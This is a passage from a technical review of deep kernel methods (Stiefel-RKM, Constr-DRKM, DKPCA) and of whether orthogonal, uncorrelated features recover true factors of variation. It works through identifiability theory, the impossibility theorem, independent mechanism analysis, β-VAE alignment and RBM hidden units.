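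Pandey and colleagues measured this on three datasets of images with known factors: 3D Shapes, dSprites (simple two-dimensional shapes) and Cars3D (rendered cars). They averaged G over 50 random images and divided the size of its off-diagonal part by the size of the whole matrix. A diagonal matrix scores 0, and the rotated example above scores 0.51. Models trained with the split loss scored between 0.17 and 0.23, and models trained with the simpler noisy loss scored between 0.26 and 0.31. Replacing the trained U with a random one raised the score to between 0.61 and 0.72.

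The trained directions are clearly closer to the conjectured pattern than random ones, and the split loss helps. But the conjecture is about each code separately, and off-diagonal entries with opposite signs can cancel when averaged over images. A random U also spans a different subspace from the trained one, as well as having different axes, so the comparison doesn't test the choice of axes alone. Rotating the axes at random within the trained subspace would have done so. Orthogonal changes in the image also may not correspond to true factors.

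The paper also derives a probabilistic version of the model, related to the variational autoencoder. Its m features are independent for a given image but not across a dataset, as with the hidden units of an RBM.

### Training on the Stiefel manifold

The training procedure alternates between the networks and U:

1. Encode a batch of 256 images and compute the centred covariance matrix of the codes.
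2. Update the encoder and decoder with Adam, a common gradient method that adapts the step size for each parameter.
3. Update U with Cayley Adam, a variant that keeps its columns orthonormal.
4. After the last batch, encode the whole dataset and replace U by the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

An ordinary gradient step would add a correction to U, after which the columns would no longer be orthonormal. A Cayley step instead multiplies U by the matrix (I − S/2)⁻¹(I + S/2), where S is computed from the gradient and satisfies Sᵀ = −S. Any matrix of this form is orthogonal, so multiplying the columns by it preserves their lengths and the angles between them. In two dimensions, where S has off-diagonal entries −s and s, the step is a rotation by an angle of 2 arctan(s/2). If the codes lie almost entirely in the trained subspace, step 4 amounts to the final rotation described above.

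Gen-RKM solves an eigenvalue problem for every batch, which is slow and can become numerically unstable when some eigenvalues are small. One pass through 8,000 images from 3D Shapes took 9.2 minutes with Gen-RKM and 3.0 minutes with Stiefel-RKM.

In another experiment, Pandey and colleagues fixed U at random values and trained only the networks. The objective ended at about 905, compared with 881 when U was also trained, and a step along the first component changed both the object's shape and the wall colour. In principle, fixing U should do little harm, because the last layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder could compensate for any rotation of the code space. The result suggests that training U makes a good solution easier to find, rather than making better solutions possible.

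The user still has to choose m. In the experiments on images with known factors, m equalled the true number of factors: six for 3D Shapes, five for dSprites and three for Cars3D. Pandey and colleagues recommend setting m close to the true number when it is known, but it usually isn't known for an ordinary collection of photographs.

### Constr-DRKM: several layers of kernel PCA

Constr-DRKM, the constrained deep restricted kernel machine of Tonin and colleagues, gets its flexibility from a second layer of kernel PCA, whereas Stiefel-RKM uses neural networks. The second layer takes the first layer's features as its input. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ are the first-layer and second-layer features of data point i, and they form the columns of the matrices H₁ and H₂, respectively. The model's energy is the sum of two RKM energies, one for each layer.

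The simplest way to train such a stack is layer by layer, solving the eigenvalue problem for the data and then a second one for the resulting features. Each layer's features are then orthogonal, because they are eigenvectors of a symmetric kernel matrix. But the first layer is finished before the second begins and can't adjust to it. Tonin and colleagues therefore train both layers together, citing theoretical arguments that lower layers in deep networks need corrections from higher ones to learn efficiently.

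Joint training changes the equations for the first layer. In a single-layer RKM, setting the derivative of the energy to zero gives W₁ᵀφ₁(xᵢ) = λ₁aᵢ. With a second layer, aᵢ also appears in the second energy, and the condition becomes

W₁ᵀφ₁(xᵢ) = λ₁aᵢ − ∂[φ₂(aᵢ)ᵀW₂bᵢ]/∂aᵢ.

The extra term depends on the second layer, and usually in a nonlinear way on aᵢ itself. The first-layer features are therefore no longer eigenvectors of a fixed symmetric matrix, and nothing keeps them orthogonal. Constr-DRKM restores the lost property by requiring

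H₁H₁ᵀ = I, H₂H₂ᵀ = I and H₁H₂ᵀ = 0.

The first two conditions make the features within each layer orthogonal and fix their lengths. The third makes every second-layer feature orthogonal to every first-layer feature, which is meant to stop the second layer from repeating the first.

### Removing the weights

With a Gaussian kernel, the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ have infinitely many rows, so a computer cannot optimise them directly. The kernel trick removes them. The energy has a stationary point in W₁ at W₁ = (1/η₁) Σᵢ φ₁(xᵢ)aᵢᵀ, as in a single layer. Substituting this turns the term that links the data to the features into −(1/η₁) Tr(H₁K₁H₁ᵀ), where K₁ is the kernel matrix of the data, and turns the penalty on large weights into half that amount with a plus sign. The remaining term, the squared length of the features, is constant because the constraint fixes it. Treating the second layer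 in the same way leaves the problem of minimising

−(1/2η₁) Tr(H₁K₁H₁ᵀ) − (1/2η₂) Tr(H₂K₂(H₁)H₂ᵀ),

subject to the orthogonality conditions. K₂(H₁) is the kernel matrix of the first-layer features, so it changes whenever they do.

The only unknowns are now the features, and their number doesn't depend on the dimension of the images or of the feature space. *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels* (2023) justifies this kind of reduction more generally by showing that when the loss penalises the size of the map from data to features, the best map lies in the space that the data points span.

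The constraint also solves a problem with the original energy, which can fall without limit as the weights grow. Earlier work on deep RKMs dealt with this by adding a multiple of the squared energy. With the lengths fixed, the objective has a lower bound, and Tonin and colleagues show that it reaches a minimum. But it may have several local minima, where training can get stuck.

The constraint between the layers means that the second layer needs a nonlinear kernel. With a linear kernel, K₂ equals H₁ᵀH₁, so H₂K₂H₂ᵀ contains the factor H₂H₁ᵀ, which the constraint sets to zero. The second layer's part of the objective is then zero whatever it learns. For the points −1, 0 and 1, if the first layer gives the feature (−1, 0, 1)/√2, the second can add only (1, −2, 1)/√6, because no other centred feature is orthogonal to the first. A single layer with a Gaussian kernel gives the same two features,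 and the second is a function of the first.

The same holds for new data in general. Constr-DRKM computes a new point's second-layer features from its first-layer features alone, so the second layer can rearrange those features but cannot recover a factor that the first layer has lost.

The constraint also does not determine the axes. Rotating the first-layer features leaves the distances between them unchanged. With Gaussian kernels, K₂ depends only on these distances, so it stays the same too, as do both traces in the objective. Stiefel-RKM resolves this ambiguity with its final rotation. In Constr-DRKM, which of the equally good rotations the optimiser reaches depends on its starting point and path.

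### The penalty algorithm

To enforce the constraint, Tonin and colleagues add a penalty to the objective. The penalty is (μ/2)‖HHᵀ − I‖², where H is the matrix formed by stacking H₁ and H₂, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all entries. The algorithm minimises the objective plus the penalty for a small μ, multiplies μ by a fixed factor, and minimises again from the solution just found. It repeats these steps, and the required accuracy increases with each round.

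In a single layer with one feature, the penalty enforces the constraint only approximately. For the points −1, 0 and 1 with a linear kernel and η₁ = 1, let r be the squared length of the feature along the top eigenvector. The penalised objective is −r + (μ/2)(r − 1)², which is smallest at r = 1 + 1/μ. With μ = 1 the squared length is 2, twice what the constraint allows. It falls to 1.125 with μ = 8 and to 1.016 with μ = 64.

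The initial features can be random or come from layer-by-layer kernel PCA. Kernel PCA makes the result reproducible because it uses no random numbers.

The published version of the paper compares the penalty method with projected gradient descent and Cayley Adam on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Projected gradient descent takes an ordinary step and then moves to the nearest matrix that satisfies the constraint. All three methods reached nearly the same objective, about −605.85, but the penalty method took 5,784 seconds, Cayley Adam 399 and projected gradient descent 30. Tonin and colleagues still used the penalty method for their other experiments because they found it scaled better as the number of unknowns grew.

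### What the layers capture in denoising

The denoising experiments used datasets of 3,000 training points each, scattered in the plane with random noise around simple shapes. Constr-DRKM used Gaussian kernels, with two features in the first layer and one in the second, and kernel PCA used three components. To denoise a point, the method projects its position in feature space onto the components it keeps. It then searches for an approximate pre-image, the point in the plane whose position in feature space is closest to this projection.

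The table gives the reconstruction error of kernel PCA divided by that of Constr-DRKM, so values above 1 favour the deeper model. The noise levels are standard deviations.

| Dataset | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1.22 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| Half circle | 1.36 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Square and spiral | 3.18 | 1.70 | 1.24 |
| Two squares, spiral and ring | 2.51 | 1.62 | 1.21 |

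Constr-DRKM did better in every case. Its advantage was largest for complicated shapes with little noise and almost vanished for simple shapes with a lot of noise. Tonin and colleagues conclude that the second layer mainly helps with fine detail.

They also denoised the data with one component at a time. For the square and spiral, the first component of the first layer recovered both shapes but left outliers and was noisy near the spiral's centre. The second component of that layer reconstructed the centre well but lost part of the square. The second-layer component kept the detail of the spiral and restored the whole square. On the most complicated dataset, the first component of the first layer joined the two squares and made loops of the spiral cross. The second corrected this but reconstructed the inner circle of the ring poorly, and the second-layer component improved the circle.

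Tonin and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour, with broad trends in the first layer and higher-level features in the second. The pictures support a weaker conclusion about disentanglement, because each component reproduced the whole dataset with different flaws. The experiment did not test whether any component followed a natural factor of these data, such as which shape a point belongs to or where along the shape it lies. The lower errors show only a gain in efficiency, in that three jointly trained features can describe the shapes better than three kernel PCA components.

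### Deep kernel PCA since 2021

The most direct successor comes from the same group. Tonin, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Kernel Principal Component Analysis for Multi-level Feature Learning*, introduce DKPCA, which allows any number of levels and writes the influence of each level on the one below as part of an eigenvalue problem. For two levels with a linear second kernel, the equations are

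(K₁/η₁ + H₂ᵀH₂/η₂)H₁ᵀ = H₁ᵀΛ₁ and (H₁ᵀH₁/η₂)H₂ᵀ = H₂ᵀΛ₂.

Each level's matrix contains the other level's features, so the two equations have to be solved together. The journal version, *Deep Kernel Principal Component Analysis for multi-level feature learning* (Tonin, Tao and colleagues, 2024), describes the Constr-DRKM formulation as lacking these backward connections. This is true of the equations as written, but K₂(H₁) appears in the Constr-DRKM objective, so the objective's gradient already passes information from the second layer to the first. DKPCA makes this influence explicit.

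Unlike Constr-DRKM, DKPCA requires orthogonality only within each level, so its second level may repeat what the first has found. Each component also has its own eigenvalue, which gives an order of importance that Constr-DRKM lacks. Training uses projected gradient descent to minimise the squared differences between the two sides of the equations. Any set of eigenvectors, including unimportant ones, brings these differences to zero, so the starting point can affect which components the algorithm finds.

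DKPCA can also generate images, which Constr-DRKM was not designed to do. A neural network serves as the first feature map, and a second network learns to reverse it. Changing one component while holding the others fixed, then decoding the result, shows what that component does. On 3D Shapes, the two first-level components changed the wall and floor colours, while the two second-level components changed the object's size and orientation. On Cars3D, the first level captured the type of car, and the second captured its elevation and viewing angle.

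Tonin and colleagues describe this as a hierarchy from less abstract to more abstract features. Their other, simpler explanation is that the wall and floor cover the most pixels and therefore account for the most variation. If so, a conceptually simple property that affects few pixels, such as the colour of a tiny object, would also end up in a deep level.

The paper also argues that DKPCA captures more variance in fewer components than ordinary kernel PCA, and proves this for the case where the second kernel is linear, both levels have as many features as there are data points, and η₂ is a sufficiently large negative number. H₂ᵀH₂ is then the identity matrix, so with η₁ = 1 the second level only adds 1/η₂ to every eigenvalue of K₁. For example, if these eigenvalues are 4, 2 and 1 and η₂ = −2, they become 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the first one's share of the total rises from 57 to 64 per cent.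 But the eigenvectors, and therefore the features, are exactly those of kernel PCA, so the higher share does not reflect better features.

With Gaussian kernels in both levels, the features can differ from those of kernel PCA. On a two-dimensional dataset of a square, two spirals and a ring, the first DKPCA component accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance, compared with about 8 per cent for kernel PCA. These percentages are not directly comparable, because each is calculated from the method's own eigenvalues, and those of DKPCA include the contribution of the second level. Prediction results are better evidence that the features changed. On five small datasets, a linear model predicted slightly better with five DKPCA features than with five kernel PCA components. On a liver disease dataset, for example, its accuracy was 74.4 per cent with DKPCA and 72.7 per cent with kernel PCA.

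Further work has applied deep kernel methods to classification and clustering. *Combining Primal and Dual Representations in Deep Restricted Kernel Machines Classifiers* (2023) trains levels of kernel PCA jointly with a classifier, so labels help shape the features. *Generative Kernel Spectral Clustering* (2025) uses a weighted form of kernel PCA to find clusters and generate examples of them. It credits Stiefel-RKM with achieving interpretability through a disentangled latent space, but the Stiefel-RKM experiments measured disentanglement and image quality, not whether people could interpret the features.

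Outside the RKM framework, the deep kernel machines in *Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines* (2024) come from a probabilistic model with a very large number of features in each layer. Training uses the similarities between data points, so there is no short list of features to inspect. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) shows that a single-layer kernel method can learn which inputs matter if one retrains it repeatedly and uses its derivatives to reweight the data each time. This method selects inputs that help predict a given target, whereas Stiefel-RKM and Constr-DRKM are trained to find factors without a target.

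## Does orthogonality recover the true factors?

Kernel PCA and the restricted kernel machines built on it guarantee uncorrelated features along orthogonal directions in feature space. Concluding that these features are the true factors of variation requires further assumptions, which are easiest to see when the data depend linearly on the factors.

### When principal components match the factors

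Suppose the factors z₁, …, z_d are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance one, and the data are x = z₁a₁ + … + z_d a_d. The vector a_k is the direction in which factor k moves the data, and its length is the factor's strength. The covariance matrix is then C = Σ_k a_k a_kᵀ. If the vectors are perpendicular, Ca_k = ‖a_k‖²a_k, so each a_k is an eigenvector. If the strengths also differ, these are the only eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, so PCA recovers the factors, with each component score proportional to a single factor.

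Now let z₁ move the data along (1, 0) and z₂ along (1, 1)/√2, at an angle of 45 degrees. The rows of C are (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.29. One principal direction bisects the angle between the two factors and the other is at right angles to it. The scores are

0.92(z₁ + z₂) and 0.38(z₂ − z₁).

The PCA features are uncorrelated, as PCA guarantees. But each has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71 with both factors, so no feature tracks only one factor.

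For two factors of equal strength, the bisector is a principal direction at every angle except 90 degrees, not just at 45. At 89 degrees the eigenvalues are 1.017 and 0.983, and the correlations are still ±0.71. At exactly 90 degrees the two eigenvalues are equal and every direction is an eigenvector, so any rotation of the axes works equally well.

PCA recovers the factors much more accurately when their strengths differ. If z₁ is twice as strong as z₂ and the angle is 80 degrees, the first score has a correlation of 0.99 with z₁ and only 0.11 with z₂. But the factors of a real dataset may be equally strong. Pandey and colleagues assume for Stiefel-RKM that the leading eigenvalues are distinct, and remark that in practice they are. Distinct eigenvalues make the axes unique, but the axes' directions may still be due to chance. For example, if two perpendicular factors of equal strength happen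 to have a correlation of 0.01 in the sample, the eigenvalues are 1.01 and 0.99, and the principal directions lie at 45 degrees to the factors.

The data may contain the information needed to undo the mixing. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and evenly spread over the same interval centered on zero, then z₂ − z₁ must be zero when z₁ + z₂ takes its largest value, but can vary widely when z₁ + z₂ is zero. The two scores are uncorrelated but dependent. PCA uses only covariances, so it can't detect this dependence. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the scores are independent. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors, ICA recovers them, up to order and scale, provided at most one of them is normally distributed.

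The RKM comes close to this but does not achieve it. Its hidden features all have the same spread, so here they are proportional to (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Rotating them by 45 degrees would give z₁ and z₂, but nothing in the RKM's equations selects that rotation.

### One factor, many kernel components

For kernel PCA, the same conditions apply in feature space, where each factor has to move the mapped data along a straight line. With a Gaussian kernel, k(x, x) = 1, so every mapped point lies on the unit sphere. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so a factor with three or more values cannot move the data along one. It traces a curve instead, which takes at least two components to describe. The points −1, 0 and 1, which yielded two features, are the smallest example.

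In an idealised case one can write down all the components. Let a single factor t be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with infinitely many data points and a kernel so narrow that only close neighbours count as similar, and divide each row of the kernel matrix by its sum. The components then approach

cos(πt), cos(2πt), cos(3πt), …

These functions are uncorrelated over the data, but every later component is a function of the first. For example, cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. A single factor therefore produces as many components as the user keeps. Ordinary kernel PCA has a finite kernel width and no row scaling, so its curves look different, especially near the ends, but each component still oscillates faster than the one before.

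A second factor has to compete with these repetitions. Spread the data evenly over a rectangle, with s running from 0 to 1 and t from 0 to 0.4. Each component is now a product cos(jπs)·cos(2.5kπt), where j and k are whole numbers, and kernel PCA ranks the products by j² + 6.25k², smallest first:

| Component | Function | j² + 6.25k² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cos(πs) | 1 |
| 2 | cos(2πs) | 4 |
| 3 | cos(2.5πt) | 6.25 |
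| 4 | cos(πs)·cos(2.5πt) | 7.25 |
| 5 | cos(3πs) | 9 |

The factor t first appears in the third component, and the fourth mixes both factors. A user who keeps two components because they know there are two factors loses t. If the short side were 0.15, six functions of s would come before the first component that depends on t. On a square, cos(πs) and cos(πt) have equal eigenvalues, so any rotation of the two is an equally valid pair of components.

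Whether the second feature is a new factor or a copy of the first also depends on the kernel's width, which the user usually chooses without knowing the factors. As a Gaussian kernel becomes very wide, its leading components approach those of ordinary PCA, and on the rectangle t then comes second.

A trained feature map, as in Gen-RKM and Stiefel-RKM, can avoid the repetitions by straightening the curve. But a network flexible enough to straighten the true factors can also straighten mixtures of them.

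### The impossibility theorem

Requiring features to be independent, rather than merely uncorrelated, is still not enough to recover the true factors. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations produce new variables that have the same joint distribution, with every new variable depending on every old factor.

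The proof constructs such a transformation:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the standard normal value at that percentile. The factors now form a round normal cloud.
3. Rotate the cloud so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones. The cloud keeps its distribution, because it is round.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1.

Take two factors that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with the values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding normal values are 1.28 and 0. The rotation that produced u and v from a and b turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, whose percentiles, 0.82 and 0.82, are the new variables. If only the second factor changes, from 0.5 to 0.2, both new variables change, to 0.62 and 0.93.

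A program that renders images from the old factors can be rewritten to take the new variables as input and convert them back to the old factors before rendering. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so no method can identify the true factors from the images alone. If a method's features are disentangled with respect to one set of variables, they are entangled with respect to the other.

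Factors with ten possible values, such as the colours in 3D Shapes, have no density, but relabelling them leads to the same problem. If the floor colour i and the wall colour j are numbered from 0 to 9, the last digits of i + j and i + 2j are also independent and take each value equally often. Together the two digits determine both colours, but each digit depends on both the floor and the wall.

Locatello and colleagues accept that disentanglement may be possible in practice. Real images come from processes with a particular structure, and a method that favours this structure can succeed. But such a method relies on matching assumptions about the model and the data. Their theorem covers only independent factors, though they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

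Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that ICA has no unique answer when the data depend nonlinearly on the factors. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the constructions behind this result, the Darmois construction. Its first feature is the percentile of the first measured value. Its second is the percentile of the second measured value among data points with the same first value, and so on. These features are always independent, even when the factors are not. If two microphones record two speakers, the first feature is a rescaled signal from one microphone, which contains both voices.

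*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) illustrates another construction from the same 1999 paper. It starts with points spread evenly over a square and rotates each one about the centre, by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and drops to zero before the edge. The points stay evenly spread, so the two new coordinates are still independent, but within the rotated region each depends on both of the original coordinates.

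### Why variational autoencoders tend to align

Independence leaves this much freedom because it doesn't constrain how the factors act on the data. Orthogonality can, and some of the best evidence that it helps comes from variational autoencoders (VAEs). Rotating a VAE's code should make no difference in theory, yet β-VAEs often isolate factors in single features.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this to a simplification that designers probably made for convenience. The encoder adds noise to each feature separately and learns how much to add to each. Features that affect the image strongly get less noise than features that affect it weakly.

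The decoder with Δ₁ = (1, 0) and Δ₂ = (0, 2), used earlier to test the trace term of Stiefel-RKM, shows why this favours orthogonal changes. Noise with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on the two features adds σ₁² + 4σ₂² to the reconstruction error. The penalty on the code in effect fixes the product σ₁σ₂. If that product is 1, the lowest possible added error is 4, with σ₁² = 2 and σ₂² = ½. After a 45-degree rotation, both features change the image equally strongly. The added error becomes 2.5(σ₁² + σ₂²), and its minimum is 5, so the VAE does worse when the changes are not perpendicular. Rolínek and colleagues work through an example with three output values in which a 45-degree rotation more than doubles the minimum.

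Stiefel-RKM lacks this mechanism because it adds the same amount of noise to every feature. Pandey and colleagues present their noise term as an extension of the VAE result and write that their model "has orthogonality by design". However, only the directions in the code space are orthogonal by design.

Rolínek and colleagues tested their explanation by letting a β-VAE learn correlated noise, which removes the preference for particular axes. On the dSprites images, the ordinary β-VAE had a disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the version with correlated noise and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. The ordinary β-VAE's decoder was also much closer to orthogonal than the other two models' decoders. Among repeated runs of the same β-VAE, those with more orthogonal decoders tended to score higher.

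This well-controlled comparison makes the mechanism credible. But a score of 0.33 is far below 1, so aligned axes alone did not recover the true factors of dSprites. On an artificial dataset that embeds two factors linearly in three dimensions, the β-VAE reached 0.99. The mechanism also requires unequal strengths, as PCA does. If Δ₂ had been (0, 1), rotating the features would have carried no penalty.

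### Orthogonality as an assumption about the world

Gresele and colleagues treat orthogonality as an assumption about how data arise, rather than an accident of training. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) assumes that the factors are independent and that small changes in different factors move the data in perpendicular directions, whatever the factors' current values. Their motivating example is a room with several people talking and several microphones. Each person's position affects the recordings, and people do not normally choose their positions to coordinate these effects.

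To measure violations, IMA compares the lengths of the changes Δ₁, …, Δ_d with the volume of the box they span:

c = Σ_k log ‖Δ_k‖ − log(volume).

The volume is largest when the edges are perpendicular, which makes c zero. Otherwise c is positive. For the two factors at 45 degrees, both lengths are 1 and the area is 0.71, so c = 0.35.

The condition c = 0 means that all inner products Δ_k·Δ_l between different changes are zero, which is equivalent to the diagonal matrix G required by Stiefel-RKM's conjecture. But IMA assumes this about the process that generated the data, and also assumes that the factors are independent, whereas the conjecture concerns a trained decoder whose features are only uncorrelated. In the 45-degree example, the true factors have c = 0.35, while the principal components, which mix them equally, have c = 0. A preference for orthogonality therefore favours the wrong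 features if the true factors do not act in perpendicular directions.

Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a statistical reason to expect real factors to satisfy the condition. In a space of many dimensions, two directions drawn at random are almost perpendicular. They prove that if the factors' directions of influence are drawn independently, with no direction favored, c is close to zero with high probability, and more so as the number of measured values grows. For the 12,288 numbers of a 3D Shapes image, the angle between two random directions typically differs from a right angle by about half a degree.

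This is difficult to apply to kernel models for two reasons. First, factors of images don't act in random directions. An object's size and shape, for example, have overlapping effects. Second, if two factors are equally strong, a departure of half a degree from orthogonality is enough to mislead PCA, as in the earlier example of factors at 89 degrees.

IMA eliminates many false solutions. Gresele and colleagues prove that the Darmois construction always has a positive c, unless the measured values are already independent. They also prove that, for maps that preserve angles, IMA rules out nearly all of the transformations in the impossibility proof, as long as at least one factor is not normally distributed. When they fitted the Darmois construction to 1,000 random mixtures of two factors, c was clearly above zero every time. In tests with five and seven factors, penalising c during training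 brought the learned features closer to the true ones. The data in these tests were generated to meet IMA's assumption, so the tests show that IMA can work when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds.

Factors are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine them up to harmless changes. Proving this is a stronger result than eliminating known false solutions. Buchholz and colleagues proved identifiability for conformal maps, which preserve angles. If there are three or more independent factors and at most one is normally distributed, the data determine the factors up to order, sign, shift and a common scale. A conformal map gives all factors the same strength at any given point. If the map is also linear and the factors have equal variance, PCA cannot determine the axes. The theorem still applies because it uses the shape of the distributions, which PCA does not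 take into account.

For orthogonal maps in general, they proved only local identifiability. If the map is known near the limits of the factors' ranges, one cannot gradually deform it in the interior without changing the distribution of the data or losing orthogonality. This does not rule out isolated false solutions, and some certainly exist. For example, each point in a round three-dimensional cloud has a distance from the centre, a latitude and a longitude, and these three factors are independent and act in perpendicular directions. But one can put the north pole anywhere, and each choice gives a different latitude and longitude with the same properties.

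Buchholz and colleagues regard such clouds as exceptional and conjecture that the factors are identifiable in typical cases. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, still call the general question unresolved and add that exact orthogonality is "often difficult to justify".

### Breaking the alignment

If VAEs succeed because the factors of standard datasets happen to match principal directions, a small change to the data should make them fail. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius, 2021) tested this on dSprites and 3D Shapes by altering every image slightly, in a way that depended on its factors and added a little variance along other directions. The factors stayed the same, but the disentanglement scores of the leading VAE-based methods fell drastically. A non-VAE method that uses the order of images in time did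 as well as before.

The experiment supports their diagnosis, since the change was designed to remove the match and changed little else. They also proved that a linear VAE chooses the same axes as PCA, not just the same subspace, which connects the result to kernel PCA.

PCA is vulnerable to the same kind of change. If the data are (z₁, 0.95z₂), the factors are perpendicular and slightly unequal in strength, and PCA recovers them perfectly. Adding 0.1z₁ to the second coordinate raises the total variance by about half a per cent, and both factors can still be computed exactly from the data. But the first principal direction turns by 33 degrees, and its score now has correlations of 0.86 with z₁ and 0.50 with z₂.

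Kernel PCA has this same sensitivity in its feature space. Stiefel-RKM's encoder could in principle learn to ignore the added pattern, but its decoder has to reproduce the altered images, and the objective does not distinguish the original factors from the directions that now carry more variance. Zietlow and colleagues did not test kernel models, so how far these models' scores would fall is unknown.

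### Alternatives to orthogonality

More recently, researchers have looked for assumptions that leave fewer false solutions. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define factors only by how they act on the data, so the factors may be statistically dependent. In the simplest version, each factor affects its own set of pixels. If no factor can be split into parts that affect separate pixels, any decoder whose features also act on separate pixels recovers the factors, apart from their order and a rescaling of each.

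Requiring the factors to change separate pixels is stronger than requiring their changes to be perpendicular, and it removes the ambiguity that equal strengths cause. For example, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) affect different pixels. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are still perpendicular but affect the same pixels, so only the original pair meets the stronger requirement.

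The floor and object colours that Pandey and colleagues use to justify their conjecture satisfy the stronger condition, although their method is designed to target only the weaker one. Size and shape satisfy neither in general. Matthes and colleagues also prove versions that allow overlap, for instance when neither factor affects every pixel that the other affects, but these require further conditions on how sparse the effects are.

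Nguyen and Fu do not assume that the factors affect separate pixels or cause perpendicular changes. They assume instead that the measured values respond to the factors in sufficiently different ways. Roughly, each factor must be the main influence on at least one value that rises with it and one that falls as it rises. They search for the decoder whose changes span the largest volume, subject to a limit on how strongly each measured value may respond. Under these conditions, they prove that the factors are identifiable everywhere, not just locally, without assuming that the factors are independent.

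*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) instead restricts the distribution of the latent features. A round normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, and the impossibility proof relies on this. Wu assumes that the features follow a mixture of normal distributions that no linear transformation or shift maps onto itself, and that the decoder is made of linear pieces. With some further conditions on how the pieces meet, the data determine the features up to one linear transformation and a shift. Recovering the individual factors also requires the features to be independent within each normal distribution of the mixture.

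The mixture of normal distributions in Gen-RKM resembles this only superficially, because it has no influence on the features.

All these theorems assume that their conditions hold exactly or almost exactly. For one class of models, *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error that results when an assumed independence fails.

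### Stable features and true features

Kernel PCA gives the same components every time it is run on the same data, but they need not be the factors that produced the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Features are statistically identifiable if training always leads to the same ones, up to simple changes. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the factors that produced the data. In the 45-degree example, PCA finds z₁ + z₂ and z₂ − z₁ every time, given enough data, so its features are statistically but not structurally identifiable.

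Nelson and colleagues prove that if an autoencoder is perfectly trained and its decoder roughly preserves small distances, its code is nearly the same in every run, up to a rotation, reflection or shift. Applying linear ICA to the code then removes the ambiguity in rotation. For the result to match the true factors, the process that generated the data must also roughly preserve distances. On several benchmark datasets, a plain autoencoder followed by ICA was competitive with some of the best specialised methods.

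This suggests a simple change to Stiefel-RKM. The last step could use ICA to choose the axes by independence instead of by variance. The new features would be an invertible linear function of the old ones, so the decoder could still reconstruct the same images.

As they stand, the kernel models meet few of the assumptions behind these results:

| Basis for recovering factors | Kernel PCA with a Gaussian kernel | Stiefel-RKM |
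|---|---|---|
| Straight, perpendicular effects of unequal strength in feature space | Fails for any factor with three or more values | Possible, but depends on what the encoder learns |
| Independent factors and perpendicular changes in the data (Gresele and colleagues) | Features only uncorrelated; no decoder to test | Changes roughly perpendicular on average; features only uncorrelated |
| Separate pixels for each factor (Matthes and colleagues) | Not part of the method | Not part of the objective |
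| A mixture without symmetries (Wu) | No distribution over features | No such mixture in training |
| Distances roughly preserved, then ICA (Nelson and colleagues) | No decoder; axes chosen by variance | Distances not controlled; axes chosen by variance |

Constr-DRKM is further from these conditions than Stiefel-RKM, because it has no decoder and its constraint leaves the axes undetermined. Stiefel-RKM comes closest to IMA, but even if it met the condition exactly, the available proof for orthogonal maps holds only locally and requires independent factors. When its features match the factors of 3D Shapes, this is probably because several of those factors set the colours of separate regions of different sizes, so their effects on the image are perpendicular and unequal in strength.

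## What do the hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine learn?

What the hidden units of an RBM learn depends on the data, the type of unit and any penalty on the weights. Unlike the features in kernel PCA, the features they learn do not have to be orthogonal or uncorrelated.

### Why the type of hidden unit matters

The basic RBM has binary hidden units. A common alternative, the Gaussian unit, takes any real value and adds h²/2 to the energy. Leaving out the constants θⱼ, integrating over the hidden values gives the probability of an image v:

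P(v) ∝ ∫ exp(gᵀv + Σⱼ [Iⱼ(v)hⱼ − hⱼ²/2]) dh ∝ exp(gᵀv + ½ Σⱼ Iⱼ(v)²).

The inputs Iⱼ(v) are the entries of Wᵀv, so the sum of their squares is vᵀWWᵀv, and

P(v) ∝ exp(gᵀv + ½ vᵀWWᵀv).

The probability of an image depends on the weights W only through the product WWᵀ. For any rotation matrix R, (WR)(WR)ᵀ = WRRᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ, so the weights WR give every image the same probability as W.

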